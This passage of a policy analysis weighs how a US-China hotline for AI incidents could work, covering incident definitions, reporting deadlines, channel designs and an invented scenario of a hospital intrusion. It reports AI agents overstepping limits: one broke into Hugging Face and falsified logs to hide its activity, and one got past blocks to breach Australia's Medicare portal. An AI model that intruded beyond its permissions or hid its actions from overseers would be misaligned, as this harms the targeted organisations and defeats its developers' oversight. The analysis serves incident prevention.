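The injured side has some reason not to take a crisis call right away. A call is easy to make, and accepting an explanation quickly can close the matter before the injured side has decided what it believes. In 1999 many Chinese did not believe the American explanation for the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. Time described a student outside the US embassy in Beijing, rock in hand, who was sure the bombing was deliberate. Jiang Zemin would have had to take Clinton's apology while crowds were stoning that embassy.

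Chinese scholars also see more uses for a hotline than American officials tend to. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, these include safety between troops in the field (such as those facing each other on the border with India), closer relations with the other country, and political signalling. If answering a call expresses satisfaction, leaving it unanswered expresses displeasure. American officials, used to the line with Moscow, expected a call to be urgent whatever else was going on.

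American analysts more often blame the chain of command. The American Foreign Policy Council argues that a Chinese officer will not answer without the Communist Party's authorisation, since he might say something the Party hasn't approved. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue more mildly that the Chinese government is not used to exchanging routine messages without oversight from above.

Neither explanation covers every case. Jiang Zemin led the Party himself in 1999 and needed no one's permission to pick up the phone, so his refusal was a political choice. Fear of speaking without permission explains the 12-hour delay in 2001 much better, when officials had to work out a position on a dead pilot and a foreign spy plane on their runway. Forms and replies that leaders have approved in advance would help a nervous duty officer respond, but they wouldn't get an unwilling leader to talk.

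Zhang Tuosheng, a Chinese scholar quoted in CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, wants the leaders to agree on basic principles of crisis management first. Beijing took a similar position in an August 2023 paper on nuclear risk, which put preventing crises ahead of controlling them. That priority helps explain its eagerness for the 2026 memorandum, since prevention is half of the memorandum's subject.

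### Whether hotlines lower the risk of war

Nobody can show directly that hotlines make war less likely, which is what their supporters usually claim. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and, as Ruhl points out, we can't rerun history without the hotline. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov believe that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have worked, but concede that little public evidence connects the centres with the absence of accidental escalation. Counting messages doesn't help much, because their effect depends on who reads them and how those readers react.

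There is evidence that a working crisis line can at least deliver a true explanation quickly. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert, which Moscow could have taken as preparation for an attack, and the military link from the damaged Pentagon was down. Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, sent a short message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center saying that the alert was not directed at Russia, and Moscow received it. It is unclear whether the message changed anything, because relations were good at the time and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help.

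The public cases are also a skewed sample, because callers tend to complain publicly when a call is refused, while answered calls can stay secret for decades. The US-China lines may therefore have worked more often than the five crises suggest, though the open refusal by China's defence ministry in 2023 makes it hard to believe they worked well.

Some analysts think another line could do harm. Pacific Forum (2022) argued that it would give false hope of settling disputes faster in a crisis. A hotline also does little when a threat is deliberate. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the centres gave Washington no way to deal with Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine, because the two governments had built them to prevent misunderstandings and Putin was making his threats intentionally.

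The lines that stayed in use had some things in common, most clearly regular traffic. Operators who exchange a standard form every day don't need a political decision to send the next one, and the American and Russian centres kept working at close to their usual pace after the invasion of Ukraine. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, recommends the opposite for Washington and Beijing, a hotline reserved for true emergencies once the two have built some trust. Every call would then still seem exceptional, which is partly why earlier calls were easy to refuse. But the American and Russian traffic was regular largely because treaties required it. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and by June the United States had also stopped sending its notifications under the treaty. The September 2026 texts on AI contain no requirement to send anything.

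Narrow scope also seems to have helped keep talks going through political crises. In 1980 the Soviet delegates repeatedly reminded their American guests that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the two navies went on to discuss ships. Their successors were still meeting in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, according to EUCOM's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. Godek and Elmgren draw the same lesson from the MMCA, adding that both sides must benefit from the meetings. The protection is limited, since Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings along with the rest in 2022. Narrow scope also restricts what an agreement can handle. Experts cited in Kommersant's *SCMP* consider the MMCA suitable for chance collisions at sea or in the air, but not for a major crisis over Taiwan.

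Finally, somebody has to be responsible for receiving the message. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists followed the agreed procedure and told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that are still unknown, and the officers watching the radar did not know what they were seeing. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry.

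## Which AI incidents would be reported

From 1971, American and Soviet officials had an agreed list of events that called for a message, but American and Chinese officials have no such list for AI. Godek and Elmgren propose that a standing dialogue agree on shared definitions before it works on procedures for sending warnings. Several definitions already exist, but they were written for different purposes, and an event that counts as an incident under one may not count under another. A government also has to know about an incident before it can apply a definition, and a company often finds out first.

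### The definitions on offer

Logogram, written by IAPS researchers, offers the definition closest to a hotline's needs. It defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually performs worse, because these need steady repair work rather than an emergency call. It also leaves clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. The definition therefore covers events that neither government wants, such as misuse by terrorists or an agent that has escaped its developer's control. The "large-scale" requirement is its main weakness, because an official in the first hour of an incident rarely knows how large the response will have to be.

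The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States but not China, has a much broader definition. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". A chatbot that infringes a novelist's copyright would therefore be an incident, while the theft of a dangerous model would be only a hazard until somebody used it. That order suits a public database of harms, but it should be roughly reversed for a hotline. The OECD's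 reporting form is more useful for a hotline than its definition. The form has 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory, and Logogram suggests drawing on it for a US-China template.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a May workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event, and incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. A message from Washington to Beijing would resemble an incident report, but IAPS prefers the word "notification" because neither government regulates the other.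 The distinction is useful because many things worth telling a rival don't need a hotline. For example, a weakness that several developers have found in their models can usually wait for the next scheduled meeting.

None of these definitions lists events that officials should always report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose such a list in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. An incident would go straight to international coordination if a model had helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone had stolen a model's weights (its trained parameters), or if the developer had lost control of the model. Nobody would have to show that harm had followed. The proposal is based on World Health Organization rules that require countries to report certain diseases from the first case. They consider automatic escalation justified when there is little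 time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

Gomez and colleagues then applied all eight criteria to ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause and badly for harms that build up slowly. An alleged terror plot involving a toxin was rated "discard", meaning it needed no international response, even though help with such weapons is on the immediate list. The same researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and did the scoring, so the exercise is better evidence of where the criteria fail than of how well they would work in practice.

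Experts who spoke to VOA after the September summit gave more concrete examples of what might trigger a report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that seriously hurt people or the economy, such as a cyberattack accidentally launched by an AI system that forced a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Triolo's trigger is the widest and would cover an agent that had strayed into a badly protected archive, while Chan's would exclude the intrusion in Australia.

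### Four questions for the first hour

A duty officer could try to answer four questions in the first hour: whether the event crosses a border, how severe it is, whether it is still going on, and whether the other government could mistake it for an attack. These questions are a synthesis of the definitions and triggers above, and nobody has proposed them as a set.

The question about borders comes from IAPS, which counts unintended cross-border effects among the shared risks, and from Gomez and colleagues, who check whether containing an incident requires international coordination. Chan's trigger is about severity. The question about whether the event is still going on comes from the word "urgent" in the IAPS definition. The formal definitions measure harm or the danger of it, so they don't cover whether an event could be mistaken for an attack. Between rivals, such a mistake can be dangerous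 even if the event itself is harmless. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 caused alarm but hurt nobody, and an AI agent that got into a power grid's computers could also cause alarm without breaking anything.

Officials should first ask whether an event has crossed a border or soon could. If not, the other government can hear about it at a routine meeting, however bad it is. If so, a continuing danger or a risk that the event will be misread is reason enough to send a warning at once. Severity mainly determines who should receive the warning. Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, whereas a technical contact could deal with an AI agent in a statistics database.

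### Five cases

| Case | Crosses a border? | How severe? | Still going on? | Mistakable for an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hardly | Moderate | For about three days | Yes, until OpenAI traced it |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | Yes | Low | Over before anyone noticed | Yes |
| Stolen model weights | Probably | Depends on the model | Yes, since nobody can recall copies | Yes, if the owner suspects a state |
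| Suspected AI-aided biological event | Yes, if it spreads | Possibly extreme | Yes | Yes |
| State-run cyber operation | Yes | Varies | Often | It is one |

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers from many countries, including China, publish models. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into it during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide their activity. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible. Washington had little reason to warn Beijing about one American company's agents breaking into another American company. But if the platform had been Chinese, its owners would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion with falsified logs, and for a week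 after it ended nobody could have given them an innocent explanation.

The Australian case did cross a border. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal holds aggregated figures and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no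 for an answer". A human spy would have behaved in much the same way. The IAPS definition would not cover the case, because it did not need a large-scale response, but by the four questions it deserved a warning as soon as somebody knew about it.

Small intrusions may also matter more as a group than individually. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed their own incidents in which AI agents reached external systems. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents with a common cause and judge them as one, as European Union rules already require financial firms to do with related computer failures. IAPS's "discrete event" wording does not obviously allow this, so several minor break-ins by agents under test would not trigger a notification. The two governments could compare such cases at routine meetings instead.

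Stolen model weights are a harder case because the harm may come months later or never. The IAPS proposal includes theft by third parties, and Gomez and colleagues would escalate it immediately. The severity of a theft depends on what the model can do, so a useful warning would have to mention capability test results. The owner's government may also suspect the other government of the theft, in which case it would probably not send a warning.

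Every consideration favours a warning about a suspected AI-aided biological event, but nobody may know for weeks whether AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues first filter incidents by whether AI helped cause them, though they allow for levels of confidence. Applying that filter first is a mistake for this kind of event. Health authorities already have their own channels for reporting an outbreak and can use them without mentioning AI. The incident channel would carry narrower information, for example that a company found in its records that someone had sought a model's help with dangerous biology shortly before the event. Neither message should wait for the other. Both should leave out the details of what the model told the user, since those could help someone cause harm.

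Proposals disagree most sharply about state-run cyber operations. IAPS would exclude an operation that investigators could clearly attribute to a state, while an AI-assisted, state-sponsored espionage campaign qualified directly for international coordination under Gomez and colleagues' criteria. IAPS is right for a hotline between two rivals, because no government will notify the target of its own operation. But the exclusion can only be applied after attribution, which takes time. In the first days, the victim sees an AI-driven intrusion of unknown origin and has good reason to ask about it over the hotline. The other government could lie and blame a deliberate operation on a runaway agent, an excuse that becomes more believable as real accidents become more common.

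### What Washington would hear from American companies

The main American rule is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the first report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later.

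Few incidents would have to be reported under California's law. The National Law Review lists unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Gomez and colleagues, who read the law as also covering property damage, object that weight theft becomes reportable only after it leads to harm. The developer often can't see that harm because it happens outside its systems. So if thieves copied a frontier model, its developer might not have to report it to California, even though Washington might badly want to warn Beijing.

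California officials may share the incident reports they receive with the federal government, but they don't have to. Before sharing a report, they must consider any risk to trade secrets or national security.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, as Davis Polk explains. They will have 72 hours, much less than in California, but the period starts only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In California it starts at discovery. A slow investigation could therefore remove much of the difference between the two states' deadlines.

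The United States had no federal equivalent in November 2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI at that time. After the September 2026 summit, Triolo still said that Washington and Beijing would both first need a domestic reporting system for major AI companies. Both state laws allow a federal standard to replace their own reporting rules, so Congress or a federal agency could create a single reporting route to Washington without making companies file twice.

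### What Beijing would hear from Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies are subject to several mandatory reporting rules, often with short deadlines, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Two of these rules, both from 2023, are specific to AI. Providers of generative AI who find illegal content or misuse must stop it and inform the authorities "promptly". Deepfake services must remove harmful content and make a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. Neither rule sets a deadline in hours. Both are mainly about content, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the generative AI rule is not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events. The two rules might not clearly apply if a developer lost control of an AI agent.

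China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Logogram. That gives officials a strong reason to want information about AI incidents, but other rules set the deadlines for companies to report them, and the shortest are for cybersecurity incidents. Under Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a fairly serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours.

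| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| US federal law | No AI-specific duty as of November 2025 | None |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI | "Promptly" |
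| China, deep synthesis provisions | Deepfake services | "Timely" |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operators of networks | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most others |
| EU code of practice | Developers who have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The Chinese cybersecurity deadlines apply to the operator of the affected network, while the California and New York deadlines apply to the model's developer. A Chinese power company that found an American agent in its systems would have an hour to tell the authorities. The American developer would have 15 days after discovering the incident itself to tell California, and only if the incident met the law's definition. The Chinese government could easily be asking about the incident before the US government had heard of it. A Chinese developer whose agent had entered an American network would have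 no clear deadline to tell the Chinese government.

Companies' own promises fill little of the gap. The Future of Life Institute found that, among the large American developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had committed to notify the government about models that reach dangerous levels of capability, but these commitments do not cover reporting accidents. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute in a survey that it had a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological or cyber risks. These arrangements are self-reported, but on paper they are closer to what an incident channel would need.

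### Eighty-three days

The OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the company found it while reviewing billions of agent runs, partly in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

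The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about 35 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the same day the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

A reporting deadline could have removed only part of this delay. Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and 29 passed afterwards. Only better monitoring of the agents while they ran could have shortened the first period. If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 12 August, its report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. But the law probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt, and even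 if it had, California would have had no duty to tell Australia.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it told the Australians the full story, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings without waiting. In slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum similarly warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members, including OpenAI, would have to meet those deadlines, but the worry is fair because a hasty report can name the wrong cause. California addresses this by letting companies amend a thin first report, and the EU code requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A government wondering whether it is under attack gets most of what it needs from a first report that identifies the company's agent as responsible, even if the company doesn't yet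 know why it happened.

Fear of punishment may also make companies slower to report incidents. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries both produce safety lessons and hold companies to account, because the prospect of fines discourages voluntary reports. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports. A developer whose agent has broken into a foreign government's computers may fear prosecution as well as fines. After the Medicare case, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, including those that make unauthorised intrusion a crime.

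Australia's own systems also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would examine why. If Chinese defenders had caught the same agent in a Chinese ministry on the first day, Beijing would have known about an American intrusion almost two months before OpenAI did. If Beijing had then asked about it over the incident channel, American officials could truthfully have replied that they had heard nothing, but their reply would have sounded like a cover-up.

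Triolo concludes that domestic reporting has to come first. The IAPS researchers accept that poor visibility at home could cause confusion, but they would set up the channel now because building it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. The Medicare case is a reason to start now, since a question from abroad can speed up discovery. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models with their developers, already has working contacts at the big companies. If CAISI had called OpenAI in June with the date and target of an intrusion, the company would have had to search far fewer than billions of runs.

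## How a warning would travel from one government to the other

If officials in Washington learn that an American company's AI agent is running uncontrolled in a Chinese network, someone has to decide whether to tell Beijing, then write the message and get it to a person there who can understand it. As the Arabic news site Arab48 noted, the White House text doesn't name the agencies that would run the channel or set out a procedure. Four proposals from outside government suggest how parts of this process could work.

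Before the September summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays a Reuters report, mentions using the channel for warnings about rogue AI agents anywhere in the world and for notices that one side's own autonomous system has done something the other might take for an attack. Admitting to a problem with one's own agent is much harder than warning a rival about somebody else's, which has little downside and makes the sender look responsible. The channel is most useful if it can carry such admissions.

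### Four designs

The oldest and broadest proposal is the AI Incidents Measures Agreement, which Ruhl proposed in June 2024 and modeled on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement. The two governments would tell each other about AI accidents, including those involving military systems, over a new hotline or existing ones. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, the US military could tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended. Each government might also announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance, as the 1971 agreement requires for some missile launches.

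*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also includes advance notice of large training runs, alongside secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Such notices would give the hotline regular traffic, which has helped other hotlines last. But there is less reason to announce training runs than missile launches, which show up on the other side's sensors and can look like an attack. A training run happens inside a data centre and alarms nobody, so announcing one would mostly tell a competitor when to expect a new model.

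Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS describe a much narrower channel in Logogram. Civilian agencies would run it, its use would be voluntary, and it would carry only factual, technical information about incidents. Accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI policy would go elsewhere. The channel would have three tiers, each with its own rules for when officials use it and how it works. The tiers draw on the Frontier Model Forum's three activities, so they probably run from routine exchanges through urgent notifications to coordination during an incident.

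Godek and Elmgren begin with meetings, which they call the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID). AIRID would have four functions: agreeing definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and consulting after an incident. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists under it. AIRID is modeled on the MMCA, which combines working groups with an annual plenary, according to the South China Morning Post. The two governments would build AIRID in phases.

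The most specific rules come from *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy paper. A government would report an incident within 48 hours if it killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or caused a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

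| Design | Who would run it | What it would carry | After the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incidents Measures Agreement (Ruhl) | No agencies named; a new hotline or existing ones | Civilian and military accidents; advance notice of training runs and new military systems | No procedure |
| IAPS channel (Logogram) | State Department and CAISI; Foreign Ministry and CAC | Technical facts about urgent incidents; routine exchanges | Scope can grow later |
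| AIRID (Godek and Elmgren) | A coordinating group with subgroups | Definitions, routine information, notification procedures | Consultation and review |
| Bilateral reporting system | National AI safety institutes, through existing secure contacts | A short summary within 48 hours | Review by developers from both countries |

These designs could mostly be combined. An AIRID-style dialogue could agree the definitions and hold the reviews, while two civilian desks on the IAPS model exchanged the messages. The designs differ more seriously on military systems. Ruhl would handle them together with civilian models, whereas IAPS keeps its channel away from military institutions because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt those. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. Keeping civilian and military channels separate looks wiser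 given how often Beijing has cut military contacts. But an incident like Ruhl's stray drone would then go through the Defense Telephone Link, where a call takes 48 hours to arrange, unless the memorandum that the two militaries are drafting provides something faster.

The numerical triggers are less helpful than they look. A hospital group could lose $200,000 in a morning, but so could a little-known, mid-sized online shop. An AI agent that spent a week in a Chinese ministry's computers without damaging anything would qualify only if the ministry's network counted as critical infrastructure and the breach as serious, yet Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for espionage whether or not it qualified.

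Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends continuing contact between technical experts in the main agencies, a less ambitious step than any of these designs. It describes even agreed red lines, which Triolo has suggested, as too ambitious for the next phase of talks. The more ambitious designs also depend on contact between these experts, because they would later read each other's warnings.

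### Who would be at each end

IAPS suggests that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and it has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats that should deal with AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The nuclear center has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could copy this arrangement, but with a deputy from CAISI.

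In China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the CAC, or the CAC might lead so that messages reached technical staff directly. The CAC is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, and IAPS proposes that it take part only as a state body.

Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments, which these four agencies illustrate. CAISI understands the models but cannot order a company to do anything, because its agreements with developers are voluntary. It is also politically insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. The Chinese Foreign Ministry is the proper diplomatic counterpart, but it lacks the technical capacity, rank or budget to direct the CAC or the army.

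The CAC is probably the strongest of the four. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above it, so Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the top leadership quickly. But the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The same office would receive an American explanation and decide what the Chinese public could read about the incident, and these two jobs might conflict.

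The bilateral reporting system would instead connect CAISI, referred to by its former name, with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutes. The two are poorly matched because none of CnAISDA's members can speak for the Chinese government, although several test models.

The September talks complicate this because trade officials chaired them. Bessent and He Lifeng have the political access that the technical agencies lack, and they could usefully sign the rules and settle disputes about them, but they should not have to clear individual messages. Bessent has only a small staff for AI, and a warning that passes through a trade negotiator's office may look like a bargaining chip. IAPS notes that China has asked for concessions before in exchange for joining such arrangements. Its researchers think the best protection against this is for both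 governments to believe they benefit.

### From the first report to the joint review

A notification begins at a national desk, where technical staff check whether the reported event is real, whether an AI system is probably involved, and whether it is still active. Triolo told VOA that this would probably require dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The obvious candidates are staff at CAISI in Washington and, in Beijing, at the CAC and the computer emergency team that works under its guidance.

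If the desk believed alarms too readily and passed on false ones, its readers would soon stop paying attention. On 26 September an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material linked to a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials found the mistake, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, citing an analysis in *The National Interest*.

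The desk responsible for sending a warning can wait too long for certainty, or not hear about the event at all. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated lines between frontier developers and the Chinese authorities. It adds that companies that supply computing power could watch their machines for signs of an AI system copying itself, which would give the desk a source other than the developer.

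Next, somebody with authority has to decide to notify. In the IAPS design, the State Department would make this decision, but the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could each claim a role in it and would want to read the text. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to an American precedent for speed, the Critical Information Communications system (CRITIC) of 1959, through which agencies send urgent threats to top officials, including the President. Unlike CRITIC, however, the incident channel has to get the warning to another government. The simplest way to reduce delay is for leaders to approve a short form in advance, which a duty officer can fill in and send without further approval.

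The message should follow a shared template. Besides the OECD's form, IAPS suggests drawing on the AI Incident Database and the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Numbered fields with fixed translations make errors less likely. A free-form sentence such as "we have no indication that the activity was authorised" might leave a translator unsure whether the sender is denying responsibility or hasn't checked.

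The receiving government should then acknowledge the message in two steps. A machine can confirm delivery within seconds. A duty officer then confirms that a person has read the message and passed it to a named technical office. The rules should state that neither confirmation means the government accepts the explanation, because a Chinese official can acknowledge a message more easily if doing so concedes nothing.

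The receiving side's technicians will have questions, and some may use them to look for secrets. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers want access to AI systems to assess their safety, and that people in Washington can easily read such requests as pressure to hand over American technology. A sensible limit is to share only what the other side needs to contain the damage and leave requests to inspect the model for the regular meetings.

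The sender should provide updates at the promised times, even when there is nothing new to report. Early accounts of computer intrusions are often wrong, so the sender will have to correct itself, and it will be most tempted to go quiet when the news gets worse. If Washington has written that no patients were affected and then learns that one died, the next update will be very hard to send, but it will also show more clearly than any other whether the channel can be trusted.

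Finally, the two sides review the incident together. Godek and Elmgren would do this in their dialogue, with officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists present. The bilateral reporting system leaves the review to a working group of developers from both countries. Developers know the systems best, but they would be judging their own industry, and a Chinese hospital would have reason to doubt the result, so officials should also attend. The review should mainly produce a list of facts that both sides accept, with disagreements recorded separately, since a meeting that has to assign blame may never finish.

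### An invented example by the clock

Suppose that on a winter morning in Beijing, an American developer's AI agent, working on an ordinary research task, gets into a Chinese hospital group's network. It is still the previous evening in Washington, which is 13 hours behind.

| Beijing time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent enters the hospital network. It is 20:00 in Washington. |
| 09:20 | The agent's changes lock staff out of laboratory results. Two hospitals turn ambulances away. |
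| 10:15 | The hospital group reports the disruption, within China's one-hour limit for critical infrastructure. |
| 10:50 | CAC technicians trace the traffic to servers that an American cloud company rents out. |
| 11:00 | The Chinese desk asks Washington whether it knows of an American AI system using these servers. |
| 11:10 | The American duty officer confirms having read the question and promises a reply by 12:30. |
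| 11:20 | CAISI telephones the cloud company, which identifies its customer. |
| 12:10 | The developer finds the agent's run and stops it. |
| 12:30 | Washington sends its first notice. |
| 12:40 | CAC technicians see that the traffic ended at 12:10 and tell the American desk. |
| 14:30 | First update: the developer has found no copies of the agent elsewhere. It doesn't yet know whether the agent copied patient records. |
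| 20:30 | Second update: the agent opened some records, and the developer has sealed off its copies. |
| 30 days later | Both desks, the developer and the hospital group's technicians hold a joint review. |

The exchange opens with a question from the victim's government. This will probably be the usual order, because a developer can take weeks to notice an intrusion, as OpenAI did in Australia.

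The most dangerous period runs from 10:50 to 12:30. Ambulances are being turned away, and Chinese officials know that the attack comes from American servers but have received no explanation. They could publicly accuse Washington or order an attack in return. The acknowledgement at 11:10 doesn't explain the attack, but it gives them a reason to wait another 80 minutes. Under the bilateral reporting system, Washington could answer two days later and still meet the deadline.

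The confirmation at 12:40 is stronger evidence than any assurance in the notice, because the Chinese technicians can see for themselves that the traffic stopped when the Americans say they stopped it. It still doesn't prove the American account, since an intelligence agency could also halt an operation once the target had noticed and then blame a company.

If the agent were Chinese, American technicians would trace it and the CAC would have to find its developer. The CAC might do this faster than CAISI, because a Chinese company can hardly ignore its regulator, even at night, while CAISI depends on companies' goodwill and on someone answering its call.

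### What the message would contain

The first notice in this example might look like this.

| Field | Content at 12:30 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Message number; times in both capitals | |
| Event | An AI agent belonging to a named US developer entered the hospital network without permission | The agent's instructions and technical design |
| Government role | No US agency known to have ordered or directed the activity; checks continue | How American officials checked, and any intelligence they used |
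| Status | Stopped at 12:10; search for copies under way | |
| Identifiers | Server addresses and times of activity | The security weakness that let the agent in |
| Effects | Laboratory results unavailable; harm to patients unknown | Patient data |
| Cause | Unknown | Guesses |
| Request | Keep all logs; report any further activity | |
| Next update | 14:30, with a named contact | |

The hospital's technicians need to know about the security weakness so that they can fix it. The developer should tell them separately, because many officials will read the notice and other hospitals may have the same weakness.

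Like this form, the bilateral reporting system's summary would cover the nature of the failure, containment, impact and follow-up. It would add a model card, which describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Released models usually have one, but an internal model like the one behind the Medicare intrusion may not. Nobody should delay a warning to write one.

The field on the government's role is the most valuable and the hardest to fill in honestly. IAPS says the channel should not be used for attribution, which means establishing who was responsible for an attack. But "this was one of our companies, and we didn't order it" is an attribution. The rule makes more sense if each government may describe systems from its own country but must use other channels to accuse anyone else. A State Department duty officer can't have asked every secret agency by 12:30, so the officer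 can truthfully write only "none known" in this field.

### When a warning is worth its cost

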